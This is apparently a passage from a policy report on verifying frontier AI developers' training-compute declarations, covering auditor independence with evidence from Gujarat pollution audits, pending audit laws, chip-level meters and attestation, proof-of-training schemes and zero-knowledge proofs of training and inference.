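A company under investigation shouldn't be able to decide how fast its investigators can read, because that could limit their independence. Hall and Thompson report that during the Hugging Face investigation, METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on how much text METR could process. OpenAI agreed, raising it from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million.

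### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best-known evidence on this question comes from pollution audits of factories. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies generally do for financial audits.

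The experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied.

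The factories also cut their pollution once they faced honest auditors, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. That is modest compared with how much pollution differed between factories.

A developer near 10^25 FLOP would have the same reason as those factories to want a reading just under the limit, and an auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract would also have a reason to provide one. A rule that only requires an outside audit could therefore produce reassuring but unreliable reports. However, because the researchers introduced all the reforms together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A regulator that adopted only central payment, for instance, might get a smaller improvement.

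Some of the reforms would be easy to copy. AI companies could pay into a fund according to their size, and a public body could pay the auditors from it. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because only a handful of companies train the largest models and few people outside those companies know how to audit them. Even with a central fund, an auditor might hope for a job at the company they audit. Banning auditors from accepting one for a year or two after an audit would help, but it would make them harder to recruit.

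The biggest difficulty is that past compute use cannot be measured again. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney and take another reading. A second auditor of compute use would have to examine the same logs, and would reach the same wrong answer if the developer had falsified them consistently. Rechecking can therefore catch a careless or compliant auditor but not a well-prepared developer, unless the second auditor has separate evidence such as power readings.

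The AI Futures Project lists several possible auditors, including a government agency, staff from rival companies, and private firms certified by the government, much as governments approve the societies that inspect ships. Rivals have the skills and a strong incentive to find violations, but they also have the most to gain from seeing a competitor's code.

Auditors' access matters as much as who employs them. At the lowest level, they can only read what the company has published or ask it a set of questions. At higher levels, they have the same access to internal systems as an employee, as METR has had at Anthropic, or a permanent place inside the company. An auditor who can only ask questions has little chance of recognising a false entry, however large the sample. METR's access has also been voluntary, and without a legal right of access, an auditor could be refused the next visit after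 an unwelcome finding.

### Do any audit laws cover compute figures?

Legislators have mostly focused on auditing how developers manage risk. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for outside audits from 2028. Because the bill follows the approach of California's SB 53, these audits would mainly examine whether a developer's safety practices match its promises. A developer's compute total would be used only to decide whether the law applied.

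Two California bills, in their 2025 versions, dealt with who may do the checking. Senate Bill 813 provided for state-approved private bodies to certify the safety of AI models, and gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Assembly Bill 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report misconduct by them. Neither version required anyone to verify a compute figure. A register would make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors also needed official approval, suggests that it wouldn't be enough by itself.

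*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two federal bills from the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend incident reporting to some unreleased models. As described there, neither bill includes an audit of compute.

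In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Each company would presumably decide whether its auditor examined compute, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

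Supporters of more openness disagree about whether to make it compulsory. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want AI companies to publish much more about how they are automating their research, but they oppose a legal mandate for that information. They would limit compulsory disclosure to matters such as risk management and incidents, partly to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. That is a reasonable concern about a body with access to every developer's logs. But under a voluntary system, a company with an embarrassing compute allocation can decline to publish it, and outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding something or wants to avoid the paperwork.

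A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August proposal argues that federal agencies couldn't impose such audits under their current powers because no statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. If that is right, Congress or the states would have to act first.

Even without a new law, a company could put its compute allocation in its SB 53 framework, as Dean and Larsen recommend. An auditor checking whether the company followed that framework would then have a compute figure to examine.

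## Can hardware meter and attest its own use?

An auditor who checks a developer's logs relies on what the developer chose to record. AI chips also record their own activity, and engineers have proposed ways to make those records hard for a chip's owner to change. With such records, a regulator could compare the developer's declaration with the hardware's own count.

### What chips already count

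Nvidia's H100 has built-in counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and data exchanged with neighbouring chips. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a compute meter but also the weakest. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs it). An owner who controls the software that reports the readings can change them before anyone else sees them.

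Even an accurate count of a chip's operations would need interpreting. It would include repeat calculations of intermediate results, which the EU guidelines exclude, and a total for the whole chip doesn't show which model the operations were used for.

*flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes a small software prototype that estimates a training run's FLOP from the chips' power use, memory activity and data traffic, without seeing the code. The experimenter ran short imitation training runs in 88 configurations on two V100s, an older Nvidia chip. On runs not used to calibrate the software, the median error was 10.4 percent, within the 30 percent margin that the European Commission allows developers.

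The experimenter then tried to fool the estimator by changing how the training ran. The best strategy raised the median error to about 25 percent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 percent too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP appear to be 9.4 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold.

These results are promising, but they cover only two chips. A frontier cluster has tens of thousands, and its jobs are less uniform. The attacks changed the training but didn't tamper with the readings, which came from Nvidia's monitoring software. A developer that could falsify those readings wouldn't need to disguise the work.

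Researchers also lack public data from large clusters to test such tools on. Under a 2026 proposal, publicly funded computing centres would publish their chips' telemetry, labelled to show whether each job was training, inference (running a finished model) or non-AI computing. Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and whose operators helped develop the open model Apertus, could be the first to take part. The centres could later add measurements that an operator doesn't control, such as the electromagnetic signals that chips give off.

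The data would help researchers build better classifiers, but regulators couldn't use it to check any developer's declaration. Participation would be voluntary, so the readings would come from clusters that nobody suspects.

### Three designs for a built-in meter

The simplest design adds licences to the existing counters. A licence here is a signed message that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the examples of a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip would shut down or slow down until its owner obtained another licence.

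*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a usage meter that runs in firmware and counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. All AI chips can already count these. But cycles measure time, so a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second counts 5.4 trillion in an hour whether it is multiplying numbers or waiting for data. To convert cycles to FLOP, a regulator would still have to assume a utilisation rate, the share of the chip's peak throughput that was actually used.

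A second design spreads the meter across the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip can't work without. A block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. Because the number changes every time, the owner can't use a licence twice.

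Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

Petrie aims to stop people using large numbers of stolen or diverted chips, but the licences would also help a regulator check a developer's declaration. The authority would know how much work it had licensed each chip to do, which sets an upper limit on what the chip did. The real figure could be much lower, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip restarts. But the authority could also switch off a developer's chips by refusing to renew the licences, which is far more power than a regulator needs to check a declaration.

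A third design, FlexHEG (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), places a second processor between the AI chip and everything outside it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor and the AI chip share a sealed enclosure, and if anyone tries to break in, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys inside.

When the chip finishes a piece of work, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to the result, recording how many operations went into it. The next chip to use that result adds its own operations to the count and issues a new receipt. By the end of training, the receipts give the total number of operations that went into the model, starting from its random initial values.

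Simply adding up receipts would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 5 units of computation and sends the result to chips B and C, which perform 3 units each. Chip D combines their results and adds 1 unit. The receipts from B and C each show 8 units because both include A's work, so adding them to D's unit gives 17 instead of the true total of 12. The guarantee processors therefore have to track both the number of operations behind each result and where those operations came from.

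| | Adapted counters | Security blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Cycles or operations on one chip | Allowance left in each block | Operations behind each result, and possibly the data used |
| Who can read it | The owner, who can pass it on | The authority knows what it licensed, but not what the chip used | Only those for whom the processor encrypts the receipt |
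| Double counting | One total per chip, with no link to a model | Several blocks may count the same work, so nobody can simply add their counts | Receipts track where operations came from |
| Maturity | The counters exist, but adequate protection from the owner doesn't | A published circuit design | A published concept with several unsolved problems |

Of the three, only the guarantee processor could show how many operations went into a particular model, the figure the EU threshold applies to. It could also keep the exact figure private by certifying only that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP. If that certificate wasn't enough, a regulator's representative could read the detailed receipts on site, under the developer's supervision.

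Receipts cover only chips that have a guarantee processor. A developer could generate synthetic data on ordinary chips and then load it as if it were text from the web. The receipts would leave out the compute used to generate the data, although the EU counts that compute if the data stays private. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that a developer could disguise compute as training data, and says the problem is probably solvable.

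A developer could also train the parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately, and a guarantee processor that monitored only one part would have no simple way to detect that the part belonged to a larger model.

Each design also has a weak point. Ansari notes that the security blocks are spread across the surface of the chip with no single barrier around them. A guarantee processor is easier to protect, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole meter. No one has published figures on how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip down.

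Ansari proposes using adapted counters soon for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and guarantee processors later for international agreements. Adapted counters would work less well for developers that train on their own chips, because those developers would be reporting their own use.

### Sensors outside the chip

Sensors could give a regulator readings from existing chips. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use such sensors in compute accounting. Each compares what the hardware did with what the declared work should have required. This comparison is difficult because utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it.

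One option is to count the hours that each chip was active, for example with an electricity meter on each server's power supply. The regulator then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

Explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The regulator assumes a high utilisation, so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than expected. This can make an honest developer look suspicious. At an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, training Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would need about 21.3 million H100-hours. Meta used 30.8 million. At 40 percent utilisation, the other 9.5 million hours would look like an undeclared run of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

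Assuming 35 percent would account for nearly all of Meta's hours, but a developer that achieved 50 percent could then hide a second run. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what developers have achieved in similar work, and offering technical help to those that fall short.

Another option is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, by multiplying the energy they consumed by the operations they perform per unit of energy. That rate depends on the kind of work, the number format, the chip's clock speed and how well the building is cooled. The same power reading may therefore correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training a model or running one.

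This method doesn't require the regulator to assume a utilisation rate, but the regulator has to decide how much recalculation to allow. Allowing none would make an honest developer that recalculates intermediate results look suspicious. If the regulator allows one repeated operation for every three declared, a developer that stores those results instead could use the allowance for undeclared work. The method is easier to apply to chips that run finished models for customers, because that work normally involves no recalculation.

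The last option is for the regulator to check patterns of power use and data traffic. It counts an hour as explained only if the readings match what a declared job should produce. The regulator doesn't need a utilisation figure, but it must know the expected pattern, perhaps from running the same job on similar chips that it trusts. It also has to assume that a developer can't finish the job in fewer hours while imitating the original pattern. Baker and colleagues say it would be valuable to find out whether developers could do this.

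Combining the chip-hour and pattern methods seems most promising. If a developer found a way to exceed the assumed utilisation, this would probably alter the pattern and prompt questions. The chip-hour and power methods combine less well for training. The first assumes that the developer ran the job as efficiently as possible, which usually involves some recalculation, while the second, at its strictest, assumes that the chips recalculated nothing.

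A few standard meters can measure a whole site's power use, but measuring each chip precisely might require redesigning the servers to fit thousands of sensors. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The developer would want to examine a sample of the sensors to make sure they weren't collecting its secrets.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a cluster. These would give a regulator raw evidence of how a developer used its compute, to compare with the work it declared. The proposal explicitly does not address undeclared chips.

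### How a chip attests to its software

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. The H100 can already produce one, because it has a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. Companies mainly use this to keep their data private on rented machines.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes such an exchange in a standard from OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protection. If a regulator were doing the checking, it would work roughly like this:

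1. The regulator sends a challenge, a random number that it will use only once, so the developer can't replay an old answer.
2. The hardware measures the software by calculating a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone has changed the software.
3. The chip signs the challenge and the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The regulator uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the manufacturer hasn't revoked it. It then compares the hash with that of the software the developer declared.

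If everything matches, the regulator knows that a particular chip was running particular software at the time. It doesn't know how many operations the software performed or what data it used, unless the software records them. To cover a month-long training run, the regulator would have to repeat the challenge or rely on such a record.

OPAQUE says it has run its exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. This is a working demonstration, although the exchange is designed to decide whether a customer's machine may unlock a model. Outsiders can verify only part of OPAQUE's claim, because the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the GPU's signature.

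Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and a valid signature can't reveal whether an attacker has already extracted the key.

Scale is another limit. In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reported that the protected mode on GPUs didn't yet support jobs that ran across several GPUs, so it couldn't be used for any frontier training run. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this support, so the limit may not apply to newer chips.

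Attestation also can't show that a developer used no other chips. If a developer has 12,000 chips and tells the regulator about 10,000, all 10,000 can pass every check while the other 2,000 train an undeclared model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of the rest have no known owner. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, enough to cross the EU threshold, is about 0.05 percent of the world total.

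Attestation is much more useful when the regulator has a good list of the developer's chips. If sales records show that the developer bought 12,000 chips, the regulator can send each one a challenge and, if only 10,000 respond, ask what happened to the other 2,000.

### TRACE, a common format for records

Records from different chips and cloud companies would be easier to check in a common format. The most prominent candidate is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification that OPAQUE developed with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it would govern the specification independently of any vendor, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

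A TRACE record is a hardware-attested account of what an AI agent did. It links the software and its runtime environment to the policies that applied, the tools the agent used and the sensitivity of its data. The reference library was downloaded nearly 135,000 times within ten weeks of its introduction in June. This shows interest, but many downloads of this kind are automated, so few companies may be using TRACE.

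The published description of a TRACE record doesn't include a compute total. To support a declaration of compute use, the format would need fields for chip-hours, operations and the model they were used for. Those fields would be simple to add, but a regulator would still need a trustworthy meter to fill them in.

TRACE records can be accurate and still omit some of a developer's compute use, because a developer with something to hide would run that work on machines that produce no TRACE records. OPAQUE's chief executive says that TRACE lets people "prove what they actually did", referring to AI agents, but this is too strong, at least for compute.

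### How long would new hardware take?

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier development. They allow 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to change their designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. Ansari cites a somewhat longer estimate for on-chip mechanisms, which would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widely enough used.

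If manufacturers started work in January 2027, the first estimate would give a date between autumn 2030 and late 2034, and the second a date between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Both estimates are rough, and both count from when a manufacturer begins work.

Even these dates may be too early for the EU, because chips too old for frontier development can still train a model that exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, a developer with 10,000 working, unmetered H100s could train such a model in a month in 2034, just as it can now.

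Adding equipment to existing chips would be quicker than designing new chips with it built in. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that acts as a guarantee processor, which other companies might be able to build without the chip maker's help. The owner could disconnect an added part more easily than one inside the chip, so it might need its own enclosure. Firmware updates would be faster still, but they generally need the manufacturer's cooperation and can't be more secure than the chips they run on.

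Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data centre construction. By their own estimates, only added parts or changes to firmware and software could have come close to meeting that date.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

The timetable depends partly on how secure the hardware has to be. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls for an enclosure that can withstand attack even by a determined state, but says this could take several years and that early versions might have to be less secure. Ansari argues that equipment only needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves signs an inspector can find. He compares this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear commitments.

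Petrie and Aarne say that how much protection against tampering the hardware needs depends on its purpose. To verify what chips have done, it is enough that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. To guarantee what chips will do in future, the enclosure must also disable a chip before an attacker can get round the rules. Otherwise a country could sign an agreement, wait until its rivals slowed down, and then openly break the seals.

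A compute declaration mostly concerns work that a developer has already done, so tamper-evident equipment should be good enough. Inspectors also need to examine only a small sample of it. If a developer has opened the enclosures of 500 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the developer has opened only 100, the inspector needs to examine about 300 for the same chance.

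A broken seal shows that a meter is unreliable, but not what the chip did afterwards. If regulators presumed that unexplained hours went to training, that would cover this case too. Someone also has to inspect the seals, and the European Commission would probably need the developer's permission or a new legal power to enter a private data centre.

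## Can a developer prove what a training run consisted of?

A developer can save enough of a training run for someone else to repeat parts of it, and this doesn't require new chips. Training is a series of steps, each of which uses one batch of data to adjust the parameters slightly. Anyone with the parameters from before a step, the same batch and the same settings can repeat the step and compare the result with the developer's record.

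### Re-running parts of a run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for checking a developer's account of a training run. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and records which data the model saw in which order. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Checking more pairs gives the verifier more confidence but takes more compute.

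Jia and colleagues designed the procedure for disputes over who owns a model. A thief who never trained the model would have to invent a training history, and they wanted this to take at least as much work as real training. A compute regulator worries instead that a developer did more work than it admits. Such a developer can start from the real history and may be willing to use extra compute to produce a convincing false one.

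Researchers later found they could forge some of these records, so newer schemes restrict how a run may start and add tests that require little enough computation to apply to the entire run.

The main example is proof-of-training-data, which comes from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier then makes four kinds of check:

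1. **The starting point.** The developer must calculate a random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data changes the seed, so the developer can't choose a convenient start or arrange the data to lead to a model it already has.
2. **The size of each change.** The verifier measures how far the parameters moved between checkpoints. An unusually large jump suggests that some training is missing from the transcript.
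3. **Recent memory.** A model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage then slowly fades. The verifier tests each checkpoint on a little of the data that supposedly came just before it.
4. **Re-running.** The verifier repeats the training in any segment that looks suspicious, and in some others.

The seed and memory tests require about 1.3 percent of the original training compute if the verifier uses 1 percent of the data. Re-running takes additional compute.

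A transcript helps verify a compute figure because it contains both inputs to the parameter formula, the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so the verifier doesn't need to know the chips' utilisation. To under-report the run, a developer would have to conceal an earlier stretch of training or some of the tokens.

Choi and colleagues tried both on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. To conceal earlier training, they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another. The parameters jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the data used before it. When they added artificial checkpoints to smooth the jump, those checkpoints failed the memory test.

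Extra tokens were harder to find. The memory test can't detect them because the verifier doesn't have the hidden tokens to test the model on. Re-running the segment did reveal them, even when they made up only 5 percent of the segment's data and were of a different kind. Choi and colleagues say their tests would still miss a modest number of extra tokens in a few segments.

That gap matters more for finding a few copyrighted books than for checking compute. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 9 × 10^24, so it has to hide a third as much training as it declares. If it spreads the hidden training evenly, re-running almost any segment will reveal it. If it puts all of it into 5 percent of the segments, each of those will contain nearly eight times the declared amount, which would probably show up as a jump. A developer that used 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP needs to hide only about 1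 percent to declare just under 10^25, and has a much better chance of avoiding detection.

Repeating even part of a large training run takes a lot of compute. If a run has 1,000 segments and 5 percent are false, a verifier needs to repeat 59 randomly chosen segments for a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 1.8 million H100-hours. To reduce the verifier's compute, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat the chosen segment itself and save checkpoints much closer together. The verifier could then pick a smaller piece of the segment, and the process would continue until the piece is small enough for the verifier to repeat.

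The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and the EU threshold is about 1.5 million times higher. Encouragingly, the memory effect was stronger in larger models, at least up to the one billion parameters that Choi and colleagues tested. But the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, because the seed can't be calculated from data the model hasn't produced yet.

### When two chips give different answers

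Even if both are honest, a verifier who repeats a developer's training step can get slightly different parameters, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds that to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

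GPUs of different designs divide up large sums differently, so they add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. These differences grow as training continues. A verifier therefore has to accept any result that is close enough, and a forger can exploit that tolerance.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, tested a remedy in which the developer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each layer. Most of the differences between the developer's chip and the auditor's are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. It can fail when a result is near the midpoint between two allowed values. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one chip becomes 2, while 2.5001 on the other becomes 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor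 copies that choice where the two chips would otherwise round differently.

With this method, three different Nvidia GPUs produced identical parameters, both when training an image model with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. An auditor who repeats such a run can compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, the auditor checks the midpoint of the run, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, the auditor needs about ten comparisons to find the segment where the two runs first differ. A judge would then need to examine only that segment.

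In these tests, the developer's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. Storage is the larger problem. The GPT-2 log took about 18 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, a log of Llama 3.1 405B's training would fill about 550 million gigabytes, and a larger model also has more results to log for each token. The auditor used fewer than one in ten million of the logged choices, so a much smaller log may be possible if someone can predict which ones the auditor will need.

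If the auditor can use the same type of chip as the developer, both can instead run software that adds numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. That seems more practical than an enormous log. But when developers split each layer's arithmetic between chips, as they often do for large models, existing ways of fixing the order slow communication between those chips by 64 to 89 percent.

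### Matching the record to the chips

A transcript shows how one model came about, but a developer can simply not submit a transcript for another. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes starting from the chips instead:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses its work and takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. It calculates a hash of the snapshot and stores the hash where the owner can't change it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the regulator trusts. The snapshot itself stays with the developer.
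2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including small ones, and gives the regulator hashes of it.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of chip owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to exactly those parameters. The two sides test the transcript on a small computing cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection, so the regulator never has to see the data or the model.

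The snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer that knew when one was coming could load a false model just before it. If the developer can't explain a snapshot with a transcript, the inspectors have evidence of an undeclared run. Schemes that begin with a declared model can't provide such evidence.

The next table gives Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and works at about the H100's peak speed.

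| Size of run | Owner with 1,000 chips | Owner with 100,000 chips | 10 million chips worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

These estimates understate how easy a run is to find, because real chips work well below their peak and a run therefore needs more of them. However, the estimates apply only to runs that reach twice the listed size, because a snapshot from early in a run can't prove that the developer later went over the limit. To catch every run above 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to set their limit at half that and sample about twice as many chips.

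Shavit calculated that a worldwide search for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP would need around 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The calculation was based on 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would require about twice as many inspectors, still a manageable number.

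The harder problems are technical. The scheme needs transcripts that a developer can't forge, and Shavit leaves that unsolved. Choi and colleagues partly address it with their tests, but don't claim to have proved the tests secure. The firmware also has no simple way to tell training from other work, so Shavit expects that some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer allows the regulator to monitor. Many chips already in use may also lack the necessary security features.

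### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All these methods require the developer to show its data and model to someone, or at least to load them onto a shared cluster. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that by showing that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, usually a hash, which fixes the data and parameters but doesn't disclose them. Software turns the computation into a long list of equations. The developer then answers questions it couldn't have predicted, to prove that its secret numbers satisfy all the equations.

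Checking an answer can take much less work than calculating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, gives a third table, C. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes 10^12 multiplications. A checker can instead choose 10,000 random numbers, multiply B by them, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C multiplied by the same random numbers. This takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications, about 3,000 times fewer, and if C were wrong, the two results would almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge proofs combine many checks of this general kind with techniques that hide the numbers.

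The developer has to do far more work to produce a proof than the checker does to verify it, especially for training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes training as much harder to prove than inference because training runs are long, often involve randomness, and consist of steps that each depend on the one before.

Srivastava and colleagues and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the costs of several systems that others built:

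| What the system proved | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of training for a simple statistical model | 262,144 examples with 1,024 values each | 72 seconds or more, and a 350 MB proof |
| One training step for an image model, on 16 images | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step for a language model | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |

VeriLoRA's language model result is less impressive than the model's size suggests, because the system proves a type of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small addition to it. Even for this limited training, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take nearly three days.

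Baker and colleagues estimate that a proof of a full training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, a proof for Llama 3.1 405B would occupy all of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips for nearly 90 years, if each performed like an H100.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think developers can avoid most of this overhead by proving only a sample of steps. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the model's design, the data and the initial parameters. During training, its chips would publish hashes of intermediate results, and an auditor's device would record hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor would then choose steps at random, and the developer would have to re-run them and prove that they matched all three sets of hashes. The developer could also prove that its running total of compute had stayed below a threshold.

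Sampling has already worked on the smaller problem of checking the output of finished models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) applied it to several models, including one with 7 billion parameters. Proving time fell from minutes to milliseconds.

For a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent to the developer's costs. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months, which means mid-2029. Their evidence doesn't fully support their title's claim that this "is possible", because nobody has built the system and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, which excludes many of today's frontier models.

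Other researchers have reduced the computation a proof requires by certifying a model's score instead of its training. In the "proof of training" that *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents for language models, the developer commits to a finished model and proves how well it does on a set of test passages. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the computation needed for such a proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. That makes it practical for large models but useless for checking a compute figure, since a developer could reach the same score with very different amounts of compute. A regulator that accepts a "proof of training" has to ask whether it certifies the training run or only the score.

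### Proving that a model produced a reply

Proofs of inference (running a finished model) have advanced much further than proofs of training. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, lets a company prove that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's parameters.

The company first commits to the model, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It can then produce a proof for each request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, from Help Net Security, gives the results for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads can check it in about 17 seconds.

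According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Anthropic found that making the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for running models, took to process prompts.

FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so it would need around nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours with the same model.

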